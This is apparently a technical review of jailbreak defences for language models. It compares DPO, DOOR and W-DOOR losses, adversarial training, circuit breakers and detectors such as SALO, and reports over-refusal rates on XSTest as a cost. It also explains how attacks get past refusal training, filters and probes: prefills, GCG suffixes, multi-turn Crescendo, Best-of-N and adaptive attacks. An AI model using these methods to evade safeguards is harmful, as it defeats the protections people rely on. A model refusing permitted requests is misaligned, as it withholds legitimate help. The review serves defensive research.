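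Gemma-2-9B gained very little from harmful-opening training. Coalson and Hong did not run their prefilling test on the models trained this way, so we can't tell whether the training failed altogether on Gemma or protected it against prefills but not other attacks. They did find that FlipAttack still worked because it suppressed the activity of the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity as the model wrote its answer reduced ASR to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Refusal in this model therefore still depended heavily on one direction.

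An attacker who keeps trying could also overcome some of the protection. With 7,200 attempts, the Best-of-N attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the original Llama-2-7B and 58% after harmful-opening training. On Gemma-2-2B, the training reduced the success rate from 82% to 12%.

### Why direct preference optimisation stops reinforcing refusals

Zhao and colleagues argue that the choice of loss matters as well as the examples. Their main target is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In safety training, its preferred answer is the refusal r and its rejected answer is the harmful answer h. Write P₀ for the model before training, and let

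ρᵣ = P(r | x) / P₀(r | x)

ρₕ = P(h | x) / P₀(h | x)

These ratios show how much more or less likely each answer has become. The DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β × log ρᵣ − β × log ρₕ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant. The loss depends only on the margin m = log ρᵣ − log ρₕ, so we can write it as −log σ(βm). Its derivative with respect to m is −βw, where

w = 1 / (1 + e^(βm))

DPO raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, and the weight w multiplies both effects. The weight starts at 0.5, when the margin m is zero, and shrinks towards zero as m grows.

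However, the margin can grow without the refusal becoming any more likely. In an invented example that treats each kind of answer as a single option, suppose the original model refuses 30% of the time, answers harmfully 60% of the time and does something else 10% of the time. After some training, these figures are 20%, 0.01% and 79.99%. The refusal is now two-thirds as likely as before and the harmful answer is 6,000 times less likely, so ρᵣ / ρₕ is 4,000. With β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, e^(βm) is the square root of 4,000, or about 63. The weight is then about 1.6%, roughly a thirtieth of its starting value. DPO has almost stopped training on this pair, although the model refuses less often than it did originally.

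Long answers make this even easier. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 100-token harmful answer by 9.5%, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely. That reduces w to 0.7%, even if the refusal's probability doesn't change.

The example also shows a second problem. DPO compares two particular answers and doesn't directly control the probability of any others, so probability taken from the harmful answer can move to other text, possibly including a different harmful answer.

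Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned a lower probability to the tokens of the refusal that should follow than the original model did. Adding harmful openings to the training data made DPO models more resistant to prefilling, but the gain was smaller than for models trained to imitate the refusal directly.

### DOOR and W-DOOR

The alternative they propose, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), separates the two goals that DPO combines:

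L_DOOR = −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log ρₕ)

The first term is harmful-opening training. The second is negative preference optimisation, an existing method that makes the model "unlearn" the harmful answer. The weight on this unlearning starts at 1 and fades as the harmful answer becomes less likely. This matters because pushing the probability down without limit damages the model. Gemma produced gibberish when Zhao and colleagues tried it. They also add a third term, as Qi and colleagues did, to preserve ordinary answers.

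According to the paper's analysis, DOOR pushes the refusal up with a constant weight of 1, but this slightly overstates the difference from DPO. Raising log P(r | x) lifts the refusal's score, but it also lowers every answer's score, including the refusal's, in proportion to that answer's probability. The net push on the refusal from this term is therefore proportional to 1 − P(r | x), which shrinks only as the refusal becomes likely. In the invented example, where the model refuses 20% of the time, this push would still be at 80% of its maximum, while DPO's would have nearly stopped.

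A weighted version, W-DOOR, concentrates on the tokens that matter most for refusing. Each token of the refusal gets the weight

weightₜ = [P*(rₜ) / P₀(rₜ)]^(1/τ)

where both probabilities take the earlier text as given, P* is a model trained for safety, and τ controls how much the weights vary. For P*, Zhao and colleagues used a DPO model. It may be poor at refusing after a harmful opening, but comparing it with the original still shows which words safety training favours. With τ = 5, a word that the DPO model considers 32 times more likely than the original does gets a weight of 2, and one it considers equally likely gets a weight of 1. In practice, words like "cannot" get high weights, although the weights are noisy.

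The training data included 400 harmful requests, 180 from SORRY-Bench and 220 from HEx-PHI. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "harmful-opening training" row is Zhao and colleagues' version of the method from Qi and colleagues.

| Model and training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Harmful-opening training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
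| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| TAR | 53.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 |
| Harmful-opening training | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 |
| DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 |

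Zhao and colleagues tested the published Llama versions of two defences from other groups: representation rerouting (RR, or circuit breakers) and TAR, which is meant to stop fine-tuning from removing safeguards.

On Llama-3-8B, W-DOOR reduced successful prefilling attacks by 94%, successful GCG suffix attacks by 70% and successful multi-turn attacks by only 14%. Most of the prefilling gain comes from training on harmful openings, which alone lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to 7.1%. The unlearning term seems to help more against suffix attacks, where DOOR's ASR is 9.3%, compared with 14.3% without the term.

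General ability suffered little. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, was 57.3% for W-DOOR on Llama and 57.7% for the original.

The over-refusal results are harder to trust, so it is unclear how much these methods increase unnecessary refusals. Zhao and colleagues report that the original models refused 41% and 42% of "safe" XSTest prompts, while Coalson and Hong found refusal rates of 2% for models of the same type and size. Zhao and colleagues' paper gives the number of safe prompts as 350, but XSTest has only 250, so unsafe prompts may have been mixed in. The rates for DOOR and W-DOOR are also identical on Llama and Gemma to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

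### Does a prefilling score measure general robustness?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rank consistently across attacks and that prefilling ASR is therefore "a reliable measure of overall robustness". They then use prefilling ASR alone to compare the robustness of checkpoints from different stages of training. If their conclusion is wrong, this procedure could select a checkpoint that resists prefilling but few other attacks.

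RR is a large exception in the paper's own table. It does far worse than W-DOOR against prefills, at 33.8% compared with 3.4%, but has the best score on all three other attacks. An evaluator who chose between the two by prefilling score would pick W-DOOR, which was twice as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

We can measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the seven Llama models, the prefilling ranking has a correlation of 0.56 with the GCG ranking and 0.47 with the multi-turn ranking. Without RR, which works differently and had a misleading prefilling score, these rise to 0.87 and 0.85. Seven models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern makes sense. Four of the remaining six share the same starting model and training requests and differ mainly in the loss, so whatever made one of them better against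 prefills may well have helped against the other attacks.

Even among similar models, it is doubtful that protection against prefilling extends to multi-turn attacks. On Gemma, DPO's prefilling ASR was more than six times DOOR's, but its multi-turn ASR was lower, at 44.6% compared with 52.5%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the gap is about eight conversations out of roughly 100. W-DOOR's multi-turn gain on Llama is also weak evidence, since it gave harmful answers in 42 of 94 conversations, compared with 49 for the original model. RR gave harmful answers in 20, which is clearly lower than both.

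Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-turn gains are marginal and suggest the cause is a lack of multi-turn examples in the training data. They also observe that W-DOOR became more resistant as conversations got longer, while most other methods became less resistant. However, only 12 of the 94 Llama conversations had more than six turns, which is too few to establish a trend.

The rankings also depend on how the researchers ran the attacks. They generated the multi-turn conversations by running Crescendo against the original model, then gave every trained model the same conversations. Each trained model wrote only the last answer, since the original model had written the earlier ones. This could make the defence look too weak, because the trained model had no chance to refuse at an earlier turn, or too strong, because the attacker couldn't react to a refusal.

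All the conversations had ended in a harmful answer when Crescendo first ran, yet the original model's ASR on them was only 52.1%. Random sampling and differences between judges could both explain this. The judge's instructions also varied between attacks. In multi-turn attacks, an answer counted as harmful if it indirectly helped with the attacker's goal, while in suffix attacks a vague or minimal answer did not count. It is therefore safer to compare models within a column of the table than to compare columns.

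For GCG and AutoDAN, the researchers again optimised the attacks on the original model and reused them. A suffix may fail simply because training has changed the model it was designed for, as the poor transfer between Llama-2 models in earlier work suggests. However, the reused attacks worked better on TAR, which is also a modified Llama-3-8B, than on the original, so changing the model's parameters was not enough by itself to defeat them. An attacker who optimised new suffixes against W-DOOR might still get a success rate well above 9.3%.

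### Separating new attacks from new requests

Zhao and colleagues describe the transfer to suffix attacks as particularly strong, even on the out-of-distribution HarmBench requests. But those tests changed both the attack family and the requests, so they don't separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows which combinations they tested.

| | SORRY-Bench requests (set used in training) | HarmBench requests (new set) |
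|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (attack used in training) | Tested | Missing |
| GCG and AutoDAN (new attacks) | Missing | Tested |

The paper's appendix doesn't fill either gap. If prefills on HarmBench also gave W-DOOR an ASR of about 3%, the new attack would be the likely reason for the 9.3% with GCG. If prefills on HarmBench gave 9% and GCG on SORRY-Bench gave 3%, the new requests would be the likelier cause. A full comparison would also run all four combinations on the original model, because some requests are easier to attack even before the training.

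The multi-turn test on SORRY-Bench and the tests by Qi and colleagues on HEx-PHI avoid this problem. In both, only the attack changed, and the protection weakened.

The choice of requests may also have affected the comparison with RR. RR's developers trained it on data resembling HarmBench, so the requests in the suffix tests were closer to its training data than to W-DOOR's. This could explain some of RR's lead against GCG and AutoDAN, but it can't easily explain RR's lead in the multi-turn test, whose requests came from a set used to train W-DOOR but not RR.

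### Training against prompt attacks and testing with prefills

If prefilling measured general robustness, a defence that stopped many other attacks should also stop prefills. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed alignment lets us test this. They designed it for attacks that work through the prompt, and its training data contain no harmful openings.

Because removing a single refusal direction is often enough to stop a model refusing, their training tries to create backups. It repeats three steps:

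1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove that direction and all the earlier ones from the model's states whenever it processes a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original's.

The second step works like removing a single refusal direction, except that the researchers first convert the directions found so far into ones perpendicular to one another, then subtract the state's component along each.

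After ten rounds of training on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model whose training removed just the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised it to 97%.

With this method, the attack success rate averaged 1.6% across five models and six prompt attacks, compared with 11.1% for harmful-opening training. It also caused much less over-refusal on XSTest, but this comparison is not quite fair because its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts.

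Coalson and Hong tested prefilling with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative opening. Average ASR fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, so some protection carried over. But results varied widely by model: ASR was at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and on Qwen2.5-14B, and between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B was the most vulnerable of the five models to prefills, even though it had the lowest average ASR against prompt attacks, at 0.5%.

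A plausible reason is that every refusal in the training data begins at the first word of the answer. The model may learn several independent ways to start refusing without learning to refuse once it has agreed. But this doesn't explain why the other models did so much better. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need explicit training on prefills.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a method that trains a model to plan an answer, check whether it is safe and then reply. Adding a prefill to other jailbreaks reduced the model's safety score by only 3.68% on average, with a larger drop for PAIR prompts. But this was a mild test, because the added text imitated the start of the model's own safety check and contained nothing harmful. The text also seems to have been in the user's message, since the researchers suggest blocking it by rejecting queries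 that contain the model's special markers.

### Using shallow refusal against multi-turn attacks

*ShallowDefend* takes almost the opposite approach to harmful-opening training. If the first part of an output largely determines the rest, a developer can use that part for an explicit safety decision. Before every reply, the model describes the user's likely intent, then writes its decision as a label such as "comply" or "refuse".

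The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on scripted conversations, half of them harmful. In one version, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the final label is correct and the model then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. This version needs no judge because the researchers already know which conversations are harmful. The other version uses a judge to score the final reply and adds a third label for redirecting the user to something safe. In both versions, the researchers reward only the last turn, because that is where the attacker usually makes the harmful request.

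They compared these models with others trained on the same conversations. The table shows the paper's safety scores converted to ASRs, in percent. The average covers five multi-turn test sets, including one from the human red teaming by Li and colleagues that is also shown separately.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, human attacks | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, human attacks |
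|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.1 | 62.0 | 53.9 | 77.7 |
| Imitation of safe replies | 24.1 | 44.9 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 53.3 | 19.8 | 46.4 |
| *ShallowDefend*, rule | 9.6 | 41.5 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| *ShallowDefend*, judge | 7.1 | 28.9 | 12.4 | 36.9 |

Even plain imitation lowered multi-turn ASR by about 14 to 16 points here, compared with 1 to 5 points for the harmful-opening training in Zhao and colleagues' test. The models and test sets differ, but this supports their suspicion that harmful-opening training did less because it lacked multi-turn data. DPO also did fairly well on Qwen, so it can help when the examples match the attack, despite its weaknesses as a loss.

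The explicit decision seems to matter a lot. Removing it from the Llama model while keeping the description of intent, the reward and the data raised ASR on every test set. The model did worse against the human attacks than it had with no added training. Removing the description of intent instead had a much smaller effect.

Human attacks were still the hardest to stop. Both versions also refused more harmless requests. With the rule-based reward, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen. The attacks were fixed scripts, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attacker.

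They then tried prefilling, although their threat model lets the attacker write only the user's messages. They forced the model to choose "refuse", added the first k tokens of a harmful reply and let the model continue. Without the training, a few harmful tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model held up better, and its safety declined gradually as k grew. On Qwen, training added only a little protection, and with longer prefills the trained and untrained models performed about equally badly. The Qwen model with the rule-based reward had weak resistance to prefilling even though its average multi-turn ASR was the lowest in the table.

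## Do defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

In harmful-opening training, developers prepare the prefills in advance. In adversarial training, they search for inputs that defeat the current model, train the model on them, and search again. They hope that a model that resists the worst inputs they can find will also resist attacks they never thought of.

### Training against an attacker

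Adversarial training tries to solve

min over θ of (1/n) × Σᵢ [max over δ in Δ of L(xᵢ + δ; θ)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the robust loss from the section on distributions, the worst result that an allowed change δ can produce on prompt xᵢ. The outer minimum looks for parameters that keep this worst result low on average.

In practice, developers alternate between attacking a model and training it on the results. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this with text classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. In each round, they generated attacks on the current model from 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds.

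The search is the expensive part, because GCG is slow and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout. A cheaper version changes the vectors that represent the tokens (the embeddings) and leaves the tokens alone. Vectors vary continuously, so the search can follow the gradient directly without testing thousands of token swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced an efficient form of this for language models in 2024. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, h is a harmful answer, r is a refusal, and the loss is

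L = log P(h | x + δ) − log P(r | x + δ)

L is about −4.6 when the harmful answer is 100 times less likely than the refusal, and it rises to 0 if a change to the vectors makes the two equally likely. The search adjusts δ for 20 steps on Llama-3-8B to raise L, and training then changes the parameters to lower it. Another term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original model's. Hu and colleagues set practically no limit on the size of δ, but every search still starts from a prompt in the training data, so gaps in that data remain.

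Representation rerouting (RR), the method behind circuit breakers, changes the model's internal states on harmful text and tries to leave those on harmless text unchanged. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes this as short-circuiting harmful representations before they reach the output. RR does not search for a worst input during training, and in principle it shouldn't matter which attack led the model to the harmful text. However, the defence only works if the internal states still look harmful, and the Crescendo results suggest that they sometimes don't.

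### New variants of familiar attacks

Peng and colleagues used RapidResponseBench to test how much a defence can learn from a single example of each attack strategy. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at various harmful requests. The researchers used a prefilling attack on this model to stop it refusing. They then trained an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and on harmless queries.

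Averaged over three chat models, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on familiar attacks and by 93.6% on unseen variants, so the share of original successes that remained was 16 times as large for the variants. Regular expressions, which match particular sequences of characters, cut success on familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but their performance dropped much further on the variants than the retrained filter's did. Writing more imitations helped the retrained filter a great deal.

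The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. The increase may be larger on queries from other sources, because the harmless queries in training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably improved partly by adjusting to that dataset.

The variants use familiar strategies, so the 93.6% estimates how well a developer can handle modified versions of an attack it has already caught, not attacks that nobody has reported yet.

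### The same string in a different place

After training spam classifiers against GCG suffixes, Howe and colleagues made a larger change to the attack by moving the optimised string elsewhere in the prompt. The classifiers came from Pythia, a family of open models, and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if it made a classifier mislabel an email it had previously labelled correctly.

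Large models kept most of their protection when the string was 90% of the way through the prompt, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size was reliably protected when the string came at the start.

The position of the string seems to have mattered more than the search method. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. But training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. After training on random suffixes, GCG's attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and fell less on large ones.

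The failure at the start of the prompt may occur because each token's internal state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. A string at the start can therefore affect how the model processes everything that follows, including the email, whereas a suffix can't affect how the model processes the email. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These models were classifiers, so the results may not apply to chat models that refuse, and the test with the string at the start used only one training run. Still, an attacker may lose little by moving the string, because GCG strings in the *Beyond Suffixes* experiment worked nearly as well before the request as after it.

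### Prompts from a different source

Hu and colleagues tested defences on prompts that did not resemble an optimised suffix. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so they could give it a harmful answer and have it write a prompt that might naturally come before it.

The table shows results on Llama-3-8B with 100 JailbreakBench requests. All figures are percentages. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one attack worked, and sampling the plain request 1,000 times counts as one of the attacks. The last column is the XSTest score, which is higher when the model answers more prompts. MixAT combines embedding changes with GCG suffixes during training.

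| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
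| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The four existing defences kept GCG's success rate between 3% and 9%, but the diffusion prompts succeeded on 77% to 94% of requests. Circuit breakers had the lowest success rate for GCG and one of the highest for the diffusion prompts. Extra attempts don't explain the difference, because Best-of-N also had 1,000 tries per request and never succeeded against embedding adversarial training.

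#### Training on generated prompts

Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training, adds prompts written by a diffusion model to the training data. The diffusion model wrote 1,000 prompts for each harmful request from HarmBench. The researchers kept the 16 that worked best on the target model and applied embedding adversarial training to them. The share of requests that at least one attack could break fell to 36%, compared with 77% for the next best defence. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%.

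The hardest test is partly in distribution for this method. The test requests were new to the model, but the diffusion prompts were generated with the same technique as the training data. None of the other defences had this advantage.

Each of the two partial versions in the table protected mainly against the attack that resembled its training. Training on diffusion prompts without changing the embeddings cut success with diffusion prompts to 23%, lower than the full method, and roughly halved success with GCG and PAIR, but Best-of-N still worked on 88% of requests. With embedding adversarial training on the original prompts, Best-of-N worked on 0% of requests and diffusion prompts on 88%. The full method has a much better worst case because it covers both weaknesses.

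PAIR is a fairer comparison, since none of these defences trained on it as far as the paper describes. The full method scored 8% on PAIR, better than embedding adversarial training (13%) but worse than MixAT (3%). The evaluation leaves out past-tense rewording and translation, the failures Hu and colleagues use to motivate the work. Testing those, or prompts from an unrelated generator, would show whether the model has learned to refuse natural rewordings in general.

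Training on 16 generated prompts per request instead of one cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. Among models adjusted to answer equally many harmless prompts, those trained on the 16 most effective prompts per request had an attack success rate of 22%, compared with 61% for those trained on the 16 least effective. Both comparisons tested only diffusion prompts, so they don't show how far the protection extends to other attacks.

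The method also makes the model refuse more. The XSTest score fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. Plain embedding adversarial training lowered the Llama score by the same amount. Circuit breakers do not appear to lower the score, but their training data included XSTest. The starting scores are oddly low, since Coalson and Hong found that Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the XSTest prompts they used, so the drop is more informative than the scores themselves. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 63.8% to 63.9%.

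### Training without attacks

If a defence learns what a particular attack looks like, there is little reason to expect it to work on another. A defence that recognises the harmful request within the attack might do better, and some recent results support this.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. The model rejected 97.2% of attacks on average when the defence was trained on GCG examples alone, 96.6% when it was trained on GCG, human-written jailbreaks and plain harmful requests together, and 96.4% when it was trained on plain harmful requests alone. The GCG version refused about 11% of prompts in an over-refusal test. This is the best evidence here that protection can extend well beyond the training attacks, though one family of attacks could still work despite the high average.

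Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, trained a detector called SALO on about 5,500 prompts, with jailbreaks removed. SALO reads a model's internal states across several layers and all token positions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector caught on Qwen2.5-7B when set to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known harmful prompts.

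| Detector | Plain requests | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 39.2 | 100 | 32.8 |
| GradSafe | 99.4 | 0 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
| SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |

The perplexity filter did well only on GCG, as its design would suggest. GradSafe would look nearly perfect if tested only on plain requests. The linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal states, did almost as well as SALO on Qwen, but on Mistral-7B it caught only 32% of AutoDAN attacks, while SALO caught 98.8%.

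SALO works partly because a suffix cannot change the internal states at earlier tokens, so signs of refusal remain there even if the suffix suppresses them at the end. This argument doesn't cover text placed before the request. SALO also needs the model to recognise that a request is harmful, and Hu, Wang and colleagues warn that SALO may miss encoded requests the model fails to decode.

Results from a commercial model are less encouraging. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories. It did much better on known jailbreaks than on multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn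 attacks but no jailbreaks or rewritten requests. One possible reason is that many known jailbreaks add text around a request without changing it, whereas a story or a long conversation can hide the request itself.

Using Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as the classifier lowered the miss rate to 20.7% on rewritten requests and 13.5% on multi-turn attacks, but raised it to 8.7% on known jailbreaks. It also costs far more to run. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

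### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the results of the new attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive ASR |
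|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the trusted instructions in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Changes internal states on harmful text | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs or outputs | Above 90% |
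| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Attack success rates were much lower in static tests. A standard set of prompt injections had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. People checked the successful attacks by hand, so the new, higher rates are not due to a lenient judge.

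Only RPO and circuit breakers were tested against jailbreaks, while the other ten defences were tested against prompt injection. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how researchers evaluate defences than about refusal training. The scores also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Tests of MELON are among the few that measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. An automated search run without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge raised this to 95%, so most of the failure came from letting the attacker search at all.

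People did even better than the automated attacks. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected subset, compared with 69% for the automated search. This score pools the participants' results, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant could break every defence.

Success rates against circuit breakers range from 3% for GCG to 100% for an adaptive attacker, with the human red teamers in Li and colleagues' study in between. The models and requests were not identical, but none of these scores would have predicted the others.

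Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise to other attacks. They say that in image classification, only adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Embedding adversarial training fits this pattern, since GCG has a low success rate against it and diffusion prompts have a high one.

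### Is the attacker too strong?

A developer could object that real attackers have limited computing power and access, so a defence that fails after a huge search might still stop nearly all of them. Nasr and colleagues let some attacks use a filter's confidence score, which a real service could keep private. A service could also limit queries or ban an account that keeps sending suspicious ones.

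Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the defence and not a weak attacker. A defence can still rely on attacks requiring a lot of resources, as encryption does, but the amount required has to be beyond current technology.

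The results also matter for practical reasons. The human participants succeeded with limited information and feedback. An attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak can share it, so later users don't have to repeat the search. A larger search budget also doesn't always make an attack more effective. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a guard model reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past the same guard 19% of the time.

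The objection is still partly right, because the resources an attack requires matter when choosing between imperfect defences. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attackers, and leave measuring the resources needed for strong attacks to later work. Howe and colleagues measured the computing needed to attack their spam classifiers. When the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the computing. But larger models took more computing to attack, and if that trend continues, the defender could eventually have the advantage.

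### Adaptive tests of defences from 2026

More researchers now test their own defences adaptively, and some of the results are much better than those for the 12 older defences. Derya and Sunar first attacked JBShield, a detector that checks the model's internal states for separate signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings. Attacks designed against the detector succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B, and up to 30.7% of the time against the full system, which is also meant to restore refusal.

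Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) checks how strongly the refusal direction is active at several layers and token positions, and flags unusual patterns. The best attack by an attacker with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. To jailbreak the model undetected, an attacker must suppress refusal while keeping the pattern normal, and these goals conflict.

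SALO has a similar result. When the researchers also optimised GCG's prompts to evade the detector, SALO caught 84.3% of the attacks and only 7% succeeded. Many of the prompts that evaded it had lost their original meaning, so the model's answers were harmless. But they set the search to favour evasion over a harmful answer, and a different balance might have produced more successes. In both cases, the people who designed the defence also designed the attack. JBShield's developers had also tested it against a modified version of GCG, before Derya and Sunar found a more effective one.

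*DoubtProbe* (2026) reports a test of another jailbreak defence against three attackers that could learn from its responses. The least successful attacker had an attack success rate of 4%, but the most successful attacker's rate is a better measure of robustness. The paper acknowledges that stronger searches can still find weaknesses.

#### Combining defences

Developers often combine several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose that defence 1 lets through a share p₁ of attacks and defence 2 lets through p₂. If both receive the same prompts, the share that gets past both is

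p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 20% and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of attacks pass both. With a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% do.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this with seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, using attacks adapted to each one. Because they attacked each safeguard separately, they compared which harmful requests got through, not which prompts. The overlap between any two safeguards did not differ measurably from the overlap between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence.

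Five of the seven safeguards had no measurable effect on the main attack. One of these was a probe that, in an ordinary test, ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacks, because they shifted the prompts' scores into the range for harmless prompts. Together, the safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts in the researchers' test, although calculations based on each safeguard separately had predicted 60%.

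#### Prompt injection

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of static and adaptive tests for prompt injection, using Qwen3-4B. The average attack success rate, based on the most successful attack of each kind on each defence, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The difference may be exaggerated, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

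Their defence, RETA, trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's task. The attacker used in training is rewarded for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, which makes the training examples more varied. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models tested. This approach may be hard to apply to jailbreaks, because they offer no trustworthy user task to check actions against.

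#### Measuring effort

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measure how much work it takes to break a defence. Their system protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses little compute checks every conversation as the model answers, and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

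Paid red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This attack took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. Most defences in this section cause far more over-refusal, but this system covers a much narrower range of topics.

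The number of vulnerabilities is too small to show a clear improvement over earlier versions. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. If attempts were independent and equally skilled, 198,000 attempts at that rate would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

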